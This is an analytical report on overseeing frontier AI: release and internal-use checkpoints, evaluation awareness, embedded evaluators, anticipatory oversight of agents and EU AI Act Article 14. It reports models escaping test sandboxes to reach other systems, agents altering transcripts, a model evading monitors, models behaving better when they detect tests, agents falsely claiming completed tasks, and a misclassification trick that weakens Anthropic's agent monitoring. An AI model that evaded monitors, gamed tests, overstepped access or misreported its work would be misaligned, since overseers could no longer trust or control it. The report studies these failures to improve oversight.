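OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. The new version may well be safer, but a pass that follows a failure is weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt, because developers who know what a test detected can remove the symptom without removing the cause. Suppose developers rework 100 models that failed. They properly repair 60, leave 20 that still fail, and leave another 20 with the same fault in a form that the test no longer detects. A quarter of the 80 models that now pass are still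 faulty. The person signing off on a second attempt would therefore want some tests that the developers had never seen.

The GPT-6.1 decision is still good evidence that sign-off can stop a planned launch, because OpenAI gave up the product and admitted why. OpenAI lost less than it might have, since it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and had something new to sell. The same decision would be harder for a company whose rival had just overtaken it. The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

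### What happens before anyone asks to release it

A release gate controls only customers' access to a model, not training, testing or the company's own use. A company that decides not to release a model can keep using it internally unless somebody forbids that too. Companies use their newest models to write code, run experiments and monitor other models, often with access to systems that customers can't reach.

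Internal models at companies other than OpenAI have also escaped during tests. Charnock and colleagues list three incidents at Anthropic in which models in cybersecurity evaluations reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. One of Meta's models reportedly did something similar. Even a perfect release decision would not have prevented any of these incidents. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

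OpenAI and Anthropic have since put checkpoints at earlier stages:

| Stage | Checkpoint | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Anthropic's higher standard for security and alignment | The training run |
| During later training | OpenAI's new safety and security requirements | Large reinforcement learning runs |
| Before internal use | OpenAI's alignment evaluation | Use by the company's own staff |
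| Before capabilities research | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of the new model to improve later models |
| Before release | Leadership's approval | Customers' access |

*Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text and other data. *Reinforcement learning* comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks well.

OpenAI introduced its earlier checkpoints under pressure. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some frontier training for two weeks. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It held back its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Staff could not use GPT-6 Astra internally until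 it had gone through what OpenAI calls a "blocking" alignment evaluation.

OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI described this as an aspiration.

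### Fourteen days and six weeks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described his company's steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay dated 30 November (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies must slow down enough to develop AI safely, but he considered a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei, the CEO, presented the wait as an experiment and a first step towards preventing models from building their own successors without human guidance. The wait amounts to sign-off only if someone has to approve the research use on day 15. Otherwise the use goes ahead unless Anthropic's staff find a reason to veto it within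 the 14 days.

One advantage of a fixed period over a test that ends when managers are satisfied is that nobody can shorten it to meet a deadline. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposed a stricter version that would cover every internal use except safety testing. The law would set a minimum wait, starting at ten days and possibly rising to 90. The wait would begin when the company gave an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights (the numbers that training adjusts). If the company tested one version and used another, the fingerprints would differ. The company could keep training during the wait, because having to stop would give it a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

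Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. According to Lotz, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the six-week delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thought this a slight underestimate. The effect is small because other research continues during the delay, so much of the progress that would have gone into the model still happens.

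Lifland expected more from the waiting period:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and the second row is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The medians also measure only time. Anthropic delayed the run to protect the weights from theft and improve alignment, and if it succeeds, the six weeks could be worth far more than three days. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since a company can lose much of its lead over its rivals through a delay that barely changes when dangerous models arrive.

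### The evidence on the signatory's desk

At whatever stage sign-off happens, whoever signs has to rely on tests, and a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. It complicated the replays of the UK cyber incident, where the one model that never attacked also noticed more often than the others that it might be in a test.

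The effect on a test score can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of ordinary tasks but behaves perfectly in the 80 percent of tests it recognizes. The tests will show misconduct in 1 percent of cases. If its successor behaves no better in ordinary tasks but recognizes 95 percent of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.25 percent. The person signing would see a fourfold improvement, although the model had only become better at recognizing tests.

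OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes several methods that could compensate for one another's weaknesses. Besides fixed tests, OpenAI monitors models during training and deployment, simulates deployment, and runs adversarial audits that deliberately stress a model's alignment. Monitoring real work should suffer less from evaluation awareness, but it is also becoming harder. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, but it was also better at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions. OpenAI's leaders therefore had less assurance that the improved results were accurate.

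Requiring sign-off before internal use makes the decision even harder, because some of the most realistic evidence about a model comes from the weeks when staff use it for real work. By release, the company has that evidence, but only because it has already taken the risk of internal use. A sensible compromise would be to widen access in stages, starting with a few closely monitored users in a sandbox, and to require approval at each stage.

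Time also limits what testers can find. For example, a three-day test would miss an agent that goes wrong only after a week of work. annawang points out that more capable models show problems that short tests are less likely to reveal, such as those that arise when many agents work together or when a model has long-lasting memory.

The people who sign off on a release also know what a delay would cost the company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts that OpenAI paused some of its work in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic announced its training delay in November, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. The timing doesn't prove that a share sale influenced either decision, and a company may expect caution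 to win it customers. But outsiders can't rule out such influence without seeing the evidence the leaders saw.

### Evaluators inside the building

Since the autumn of 2026, some independent evaluators have had roughly the same access as an employee to a company's internal systems, staff and documents. This arrangement is called an *embedded assessment*. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have long worked on site in a similar way.

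In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Changing a single setting could get an agent's activity misclassified, which made the system much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester who could only query the model from outside would have had almost no chance of finding it.

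In October Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Evaluators can examine this material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions.

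OpenAI followed in November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Under the terms in its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. If a finding concerns a model that is about to go on sale and publication is delayed, customers may use the model for weeks before they read about the problem.

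Companies' right to redact has already limited the evidence METR could publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from the redactions the report pointed out, the companies removed almost nothing important to its conclusions. But for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

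Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would also show others how to do it. But readers have to trust METR's conclusions, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's. METR has less reason to mislead them, and it is allowed to disclose that redactions took place, so readers can see how much they are taking on trust. METR found much of the removed evidence open to several interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

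These evaluators can warn the company or publish their findings, but none of them can stop a release that the leadership approves. Charnock and colleagues recommend that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and later to a government body if the company fails to act. They also want detailed public reports at least every quarter. Because models appear every few weeks, a quarterly report would often arrive after the release it could have influenced, so the evaluators also need a way to raise urgent concerns before a release.

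### Who should be able to refuse

Companies have a reasonable case for making the decision themselves. They know their models best, can act on a bad test result the same day, and hold information that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. OpenAI plans to develop voluntary standards with other leading developers "with or without government support", and says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when to slow or stop development. Voluntary standards can also change faster than laws, which is useful because OpenAI's framework went out of date in 16 months. Amodei says that good practice spreads through competition, because recruits and customers favour companies that behave responsibly.

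Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that this is enough. He considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate", and objects that a company racing to set the example also pushes its rivals to race. He supports holding companies liable for the harm they cause, but thinks liability alone is insufficient because the incentives don't align.

A company's leaders could judge the evidence correctly and still release a model when waiting would be better for society. Suppose a month's delay would cost the company $1 billion, and releasing now carries a 1 percent chance of $300 billion in damage that the extra month would prevent. On average, releasing now costs society $3 billion, so waiting is worth it. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, its own average loss from releasing now is only $0.5 billion, which is less than the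 delay would cost it.

Some of the strongest companies no longer defend sole control over releases. Amodei wants the government to be able to block commercial releases, and internal training or use, that pose an unacceptable risk. He wants it to follow a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing before the release of the most advanced models. Lifland supports a government power to block, despite "many huge problems", because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks of their own activities in the public interest.

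An outside veto would do more to counter the company's incentive to release a model than to improve the evidence about its safety. Officials would rely on many of the same tests, and a model that can detect OpenAI's tests might also detect the government's. Lifland concedes that contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. Officials also have an incentive to be too cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but rarely for holding back a useful model.

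Much would depend on whether a company could release a model if the agency did nothing. If the agency had 30 days to object and too few testers, models would go on sale on day 31 without a proper examination. If every model had to wait for approval, the same shortage would delay harmless models too, and companies would press the agency to approve them faster.

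## A proposal for agents: set the rules beforehand, inspect the record afterwards

An AI agent may take thousands of actions between conversations with the person it works for. In September 2026, Baum and colleagues proposed that this person, whom they call the *principal*, should control the agent mainly by setting its rules before it acts and inspecting its record afterwards. They were developing a version for agents of what Baum and Laux had named anticipatory oversight. Their main concern is *cumulative harm*, which many actions cause together even though each looks acceptable alone.

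Their example is a secretary agent whose principal leads a research group. The agent sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, and schedules or declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour.

### The argument

Baum and colleagues reason in three steps:

1. A person who checks every action takes away the autonomy that made the agent worth using.
2. A person who reviews only overall patterns acts too late, or sees too little detail, to prevent cumulative harm.
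3. Human control therefore has to move to the rules the agent works under, and to inspections that improve those rules.

They don't want to abolish live intervention. The rules themselves say when the agent must hand a decision to a person.

Checking everything takes a lot of time, though it is not quite as self-defeating as they suggest. If the agent handles 40 items an hour for eight hours, approving all 320 at 30 seconds each would take the principal 2 hours and 40 minutes a day, which may still be less time than answering them herself. But the testers of Claude Code approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so hundreds of quick approvals a day would probably give her little protection.

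She could also approve only some actions. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes systems that call on a person when they encounter risk, uncertainty or ambiguity, or when a policy requires it. If only 16 of the 320 items needed approval, she would spend eight minutes a day on them.

Selective approval can work well. Singh and Szajnfarber, in *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, simulated troops crossing a minefield. An AI system took one minute to judge whether a stretch of the route was clear, while a human expert took 30. In one arrangement, a person checked the AI's confidence and sent a stretch to the expert if the AI was doing no better than chance. With the AI alone, troops averaged 75.6 minutes and hit 0.26 mines per crossing. With the human approver, they took 101.8 minutes and hit none. With human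 experts alone, they also hit none but took longer (the slides give both 137 and 212 minutes).

So people can check some actions without checking all of them. But the approver in the simulation could rely on low confidence as a warning, and a routine refusal of a meeting gives none. Selective gates protect against single actions that somebody can recognize as risky. To protect against a series of harmless-looking actions, somebody has to tell the system to count them.

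Baum and colleagues can accept all this, because choosing which actions need approval is a way of setting rules beforehand. Their argument supports deciding early where to put approval gates more than it supports doing without them.

### A week of sound refusals

In their example, the agent declines each meeting for a good reason: the slot is full, the person asking is unfamiliar, or the topic is marginal. But students tend to ask at short notice, when collaborators and journalists have already filled the calendar, so over the week most of the people it turns away are students who want supervision. The principal considers mentoring a central duty and would reject this pattern if she saw it.

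Baum and colleagues give no figures, so these are invented. The agent declines every request that comes with less than two days' notice:

| Who asks | Requests in five days | Declined | Share declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Everyone else | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 33% |

Whether the principal discovers the problem depends on what she reviews:

| Review | What she sees | Students turned away by the time she notices |
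|---|---|---|
| Approval of each refusal | One request and one sound reason | Up to 15, unless she keeps count |
| Weekly total | 20 of 60 requests declined | 15, and she still hasn't noticed |
| Weekly breakdown by type of person | 15 of 20 students, 5 of 40 others | 15 |
| Daily breakdown | 3 of 4 students, 1 of 8 others | 3 to 6 |
| Rule that the agent must ask before declining a third student in a week | A request for her decision | 2 |

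One day's figures could be due to chance. If the agent refused four of the 12 requests at random, at least three would come from students about one time in 15. After two days, students have received six of the eight refusals, and the chance of their receiving at least that many at random is about one in 200.

A simple breakdown reveals this pattern, so reviewing patterns is not always too coarse. But the review comes late, and how much that matters depends on the harm. Most of the 15 students can have a meeting the following week, but for a student whose thesis was due on Wednesday, that is too late. In another of Baum and colleagues' examples, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each time for a plausible reason. An inspection on Friday cannot make the manuscript confidential again, so the principal would do better to require her approval before the agent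 forwards such a manuscript.

The rule about a third student works fastest, but she could write it only if she already suspected that students would lose out, and in the first week she probably wouldn't. Baum and colleagues suggest testing draft rules in a simulation or sandbox before the agent does real work. For instance, she could run the agent on last month's requests without letting it send anything, and find the pattern before it harmed any student.

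For the inspection, she also needs a record of every request, accepted or declined, though even this would miss students who gave up asking. A list of refusals alone would show that students received 15 of the 20 refusals, but she couldn't interpret that without knowing how many requests students made. For each request, the record should include the type of person, the notice given, the competing appointment, the agent's reason and the rules in force at the time.

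Baum and colleagues add that the record has to be short enough to use. A million correct explanations would fail their test if nobody could read them. The record also has to be true, which is hard to guarantee when agents can alter transcripts, as some did during the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the rules contain

Baum and colleagues call the written rules a *normative agenda*. It has four kinds of content, shown here with possible entries for the secretary agent:

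| Part | What it settles | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first in a conflict | Keep the calendar workable, with supervision ahead of interviews |
| Permissions | Which actions, tools, data and people are within bounds | May decline meetings, but may not send out unpublished work |
| Considerations | Reasons to weigh when the specific rules don't settle a case | The principal has a duty to mentor her students |
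| Conditions for escalation | When the agent must hand a decision to a person | Ask if a request is unusual, the stakes are high or refusals pile up on one group |

A good manager delegates in a similar way, by setting goals and limits and then assessing the result. But a human secretary picks up much of what matters from training, colleagues and conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent has no comparable professional background, so the principal has to write more of it down. She can start with the duties she already has as a supervisor, colleague and employee, using them as default entries until she revises them.

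The considerations are reasons to weigh, not fixed rules. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited requests from journalists, unless the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. No list can include every such exception. This flexibility makes compliance harder to check. A program can block every attachment to an outside address, much as a trading limit blocks an order, but it can't easily determine whether an agent gave mentoring enough weight.

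The agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Baum and colleagues list three ways to do this: training the agent to respond to the reasons, building limits into how it makes decisions, and adding outside barriers such as sandboxes and monitors.

The principal then works in a cycle of specifying the agenda, letting the agent run, inspecting the record and revising the agenda. Inspection can reveal a duty she held but never wrote down, a conflict she hadn't resolved, or a complaint from someone the agent affected. She might respond to the refusals by reserving two afternoons for students and letting them book at short notice. She can combine short and long review cycles, for example by checking the day's work every evening and doing a wider review each term. Each revision has to reach the agent before its next stretch of work, or the agent will keep following the old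 rules.

*Preposition Salad* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025), which tries to sort out the inconsistent uses of "in", "on" and other loop terms, calls a similar idea *human over the loop*. This human has power over a system's goals and constraints, according to the summary in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026). That review recommends a human in or over the loop where the potential harm is high, and considers on-the-loop monitoring sufficient for some low-stakes work.

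Baum and Laux, by contrast, count a rule-setter as on the loop only if the rules stay open to revision. A manager who set an agent's limits in January and never looked at them again might count as over the loop by the summary's definition, but would not be exercising anticipatory oversight. The revision condition is useful because without it the principal in the example would never have learned about her students.

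### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

Baum and colleagues base their proposal on *meaningful human control*, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that critics of these weapons raised concerns about responsibility, human dignity and international law, and that the main response was to propose keeping a person in or on the loop. But a person's presence doesn't guarantee effective control over a system that works far faster than people do, so the debate turned to what would make the control meaningful.

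Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and would behave differently if those reasons or the facts were different.
- *Tracing*: at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

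They illustrate tracking with a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. The secretary agent could similarly appear to follow the principal's priorities while basing its decisions on the length of notice. The principal could test this by giving mentoring more weight in the agenda and running the agent on the same week's requests again. If it still declined the same 15 students, its behaviour would not track the weight she gives mentoring.

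Baum and colleagues distinguish reasons close to an action, such as a full slot, from the plans and duties behind it. An agent can respond correctly to the full slot and still neglect the duty to students. Inspecting single actions mostly shows how well the agent handled the reasons close to them.

Neither condition requires a person to be close to the action in time or space, which supports exercising control through rules set beforehand. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how there can still be no one who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. Programmers may understand a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The maker and user of a secretary agent could easily divide knowledge and responsibility in the same way.

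Meaningful control also doesn't make a system good, since a commander may have full control of a weapon while knowingly using it for an unlawful attack. Baum and colleagues therefore want the agenda to reflect the duties of the principal's role as well as her wishes. For example, a supervisor's agenda would reflect her duty to make time for students, even if she found them tiresome.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

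Suppose the principal wrote sensible rules and inspected the record conscientiously, but the agent exposed a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues hold that she must still answer for it. They call this *strict moral answerability*, borrowing "strict" from legal offences that require neither intention nor negligence.

To answer for an agent, in this sense, is to explain and justify what it did. The principal can show that the agent acted rightly, or admit that something went wrong but give an excuse, such as ignorance she couldn't reasonably have avoided. She is open to blame only if both fail. People with a stake, such as a student left without supervision, can demand an explanation even if the principal can't reconstruct how the agent decided.

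The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that nobody can be answerable for harm they had no opportunity to prevent. Maximilian Kiener, one of the proposal's four authors, replies that people also have an earlier opportunity, when they can take precautions against that type of harm. The principal had this opportunity each time she revised the agenda. Kiener's reply justifies asking her for an explanation, but not much more.

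Baum and colleagues also make the bolder claim that, to guard against such harm, the principal's role requires her only to specify, monitor and refine the agent's conditions. That seems too narrow, because she could also give students a phone number to call when the agent turns them away, which would protect them even if both her rules and her inspections failed.

If she neglected the rules or the inspections, she is responsible. If she did both well but the system couldn't represent her rules or didn't follow them, the provider is responsible. Sometimes both are, and Baum and colleagues argue that one party's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's. They leave open who should pay compensation.

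### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives a reason to worry about this arrangement. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot stopped working, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning stopped when the angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it returned whenever a pilot began to correct the angle. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun to replace the sensors. Similarly, after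 the Tempe crash, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault.

Elish objects to treating operators' mistakes as the whole explanation when designers, managers and regulators shaped what the operators could do.

The principal chose to delegate, wrote the rules and can stop using the agent, so she has more control than the operator in Tempe did. Baum and colleagues also distinguish being answerable from being to blame, and hold the provider answerable for its own failures. But the public may not make that distinction, since Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a publicized accident, before investigators have finished. The principal's name is on the rules, and few outsiders can examine the provider's part, which is in the software.

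An employee may be worse off still, because an employer, funder or regulator can dictate much of the agenda, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge. If she can't change the rules, see the full record or refuse to use the agent, expecting her to answer for the outcome puts her in the position Elish describes. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that such failures are often outside the human's control and urges lawmakers to avoid making that person a scapegoat. The duty to answer should therefore fall on whoever can change the arrangement, who may be her manager.

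A good record can protect the person closest to a failure from being blamed for it. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, but its operators mostly escaped blame. They couldn't have known about the malfunction, and months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. A log could help the principal in the same way if it showed that she had told her agent to protect supervision and that the agent hadn't done so.

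### The illusion of control and moral luck

Baum and colleagues discuss the objection that their system could produce only an *illusion of control*, in which an organisation might keep a tidy agenda, hold regular inspections and file every revision without affecting what the agent does. They reply that their conditions would help to expose this, because a checklist without reasons is not a proper agenda, reading records one by one is not a proper inspection, and the principal remains answerable however complete her paperwork is. They admit that the conditions do not prevent the illusion. A principal could still sign off an agenda as carelessly as Knight Capital's chief executive signed the firm's faulty certification. It would help to ask what recent inspections changed, because if a year of them changed nothing, probably nobody was reading closely.

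Another objection concerns *moral luck*, in which chance affects how we judge a person. Suppose two principals write identical rules, but one's students plan ahead and the other's ask at the last minute. Only the second group loses its supervision, so only the second principal faces angry students. Baum and colleagues reply, reasonably, that both principals are answerable for what happens within their roles. Luck affects whether a principal ends up with a justification, an excuse or blame, and they accept that their proposal moves this luck around without removing it.

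They also concede that the work is demanding. The principal has to read records regularly and keep revising, and the people affected need the standing and resources to complain. Their account of responsibility covers one person supervising one or more agents. It leaves out institutions acting as principals, several people sharing the supervision, and agents that negotiate with one another, so it doesn't cover many of the deployments a company would want.

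### What remains untested

Baum and colleagues make a philosophical argument for the proposal and report no experiment on it. They list open questions, including how people write such agendas in practice and how long a record can get before inspectors stop paying attention. Existing studies of review answer only part of this. For example, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) is a three-month study of tutors who checked students' conversations with an AI system and gave feedback on its answers. It covers how people inspect a record afterwards, but not how they set the rules.

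Baum and colleagues cite two discouraging findings. In a test of working agents under attack, some reported that they had completed tasks when they hadn't, which would mislead anyone who inspected only their reports. In the other, language models did well on tidy ethical puzzles but struggled to pick out what mattered morally from a mass of irrelevant detail. So the secretary agent might explain well why students deserve supervision and still fail to notice, among hundreds of messages, that it was turning them away.

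A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give three groups the same simulated inbox with a hidden pattern of unfair refusals. One group would approve each action, another would review weekly totals, and the third would write rules, inspect breakdowns of the results and revise the rules. The researchers would count how many people each group turned away before noticing the pattern, and how many hours it spent.

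Baum and colleagues conclude from the evidence so far that current agents don't seem to meet their conditions, so high-risk uses should wait if they need this kind of oversight. A research-group lead could reasonably start using an agent anyway, with a gate on confidential material and a daily breakdown of refusals. A hospital that wanted the same agent to manage appointments would have a much weaker case for starting, because the patients who ask at the shortest notice may be the sickest.

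## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: what the law asks of a human overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively while the systems are in use, including AI agents that screen job applicants. For most high-risk systems, people must be able to veto decisions and stop the system, but they don't have to approve each decision. The article requires that approval only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a wanted person's face in a crowd.

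### Which systems, and from when

The Act divides its duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws cover. It can also be high-risk because its intended use falls within one of eight areas listed in an annex to the Act. According to the National Law Review, these uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many are not high-risk. An agent that fixes bugs in an online shop would normally fall outside Article 14, even if it could do serious damage there.

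The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, mainly because technical standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of laws, sets these dates:

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Covered products and their safety components | From 2 August 2028 |
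| Systems already on the market by then | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even if already on the market |

The exemption for existing systems is broad. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a hiring agent on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without meeting Article 14. But providers often replace the language model inside their agents, and it would be hard to argue that this leaves the design unchanged.

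### The clauses

The 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* gives in full. The table classifies each clause by whether it requires a gate, a veto or neither.

| Clause | What it requires | Gate or veto? |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Neither by itself |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Neither |
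| 14(3) | Measures match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context | Neither |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's limits and watch for anomalies | Neither |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can stay aware of automation bias | Neither |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Neither |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Veto |
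| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Veto over the whole system |
| 14(5) | Two people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Gate |

The five abilities in 14(4) match the steps a supervisor has to complete within the intervention window. The first three help the person notice and understand a problem, and the last two let them act on it. But Article 14 doesn't specify how much time the supervisor must have for these steps. A system could have an override button that nobody can press in time, and the only basis for objecting would be the word "effectively" in 14(1).

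The clause on automation bias is probably the weakest of the five, because knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily remove it. The clause on interpreting output depends on information that the provider may not have. For example, a company that builds a hiring agent on another firm's language model has to help overseers understand the output, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act doesn't require the model's developer to disclose enough detail for this.

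Overriding an output can protect people much more than reversing it later. A recruiter who overrides a rejection before the agent sends it spares the applicant any harm from it, but one who reverses it a week later can offer an interview only if the job is still open.

Stopping in a safe state also takes planning. Suppose a hiring agent has ranked 600 of 1,000 applicants and e-mailed half of those when a recruiter presses stop. The recruiter can check the remaining messages if they stay in a queue, but stopping the agent won't restore the rejected applicants' files if it has already deleted them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a kill switch requires people to specify in advance what should trigger it, which is difficult when an agent faces unfamiliar situations. That is a good objection to an automatic switch, but a person can press a stop button for a reason nobody foresaw. Their other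 objection, that some actions have no safe state to return to, applies to both the automatic switch and the stop button.

The two-person rule in Article 14(5) works best if the two people make different mistakes. In an invented example, a camera system wrongly matches 1,000 passers-by to people on a watch list, and each checker wrongly confirms 10 percent of these false matches. If the checkers' mistakes are unrelated, both confirm only about 10 false matches. If the same blurred images mislead them both, they could confirm 100, as many as one checker would alone. Adding a second checker also blocks more correct matches. If each checker wrongly rejects 5 percent of them, two checkers with unrelated mistakes block almost 10 percent. The rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, although these authorities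 are among the most obvious users of such cameras.

Article 14 mainly covers what the provider must build. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that deployers need not put the provider's oversight measures into practice. Their analysis supports a slightly weaker claim, that the duty to follow instructions doesn't "clearly" extend to complex oversight. A regulator could reasonably argue that an employer who ignores an instruction to check rejections has not followed the instructions.

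### A thousand applications an hour

Suppose a large retailer uses an agent to sort job applications and e-mail each applicant an invitation or a rejection. The agent handles 1,000 applications an hour, eight hours a day, and a recruiter needs two minutes to read one properly. Checking them all would take about 33 recruiters, so the retailer wants to check fewer. The Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, and the risk to fundamental rights is real. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research in which résumé screening systems based on language models disadvantaged candidates by gender and race.

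With a monitored dashboard, the agent sends each result at once while one recruiter watches the totals and reads 30 randomly chosen applications an hour. The agent decides a case every 3.6 seconds, so the recruiter can't veto most decisions before applicants hear them. But a serious fault will probably show up quickly. If the agent wrongly rejects 5 percent of applicants, the recruiter has a 79 percent chance of reading at least one such case in the first hour. The chance falls to 14 percent if the agent wrongly rejects 0.5 percent. This arrangement could comply with Article 14 if the recruiter can stop the agent and reverse rejections already sent. Holding every message for an hour would make the case for compliance much stronger.

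In a *daily batch review*, a recruiter reviews the agent's 8,000 daily results before applicants hear the outcome, and can override any of them. This arrangement therefore fits Article 14(4)(d) best. If the results wait for the recruiter's sign-off, the retailer has a gate, which is more than Article 14 requires. But a recruiter who reads all day gets through only 240 applications, or 3 percent, and signing off the other 7,760 unread would not be effective oversight. The recruiter could do better by first comparing rejection rates across groups of applicants, then reading cases from any group with an unusual rate.

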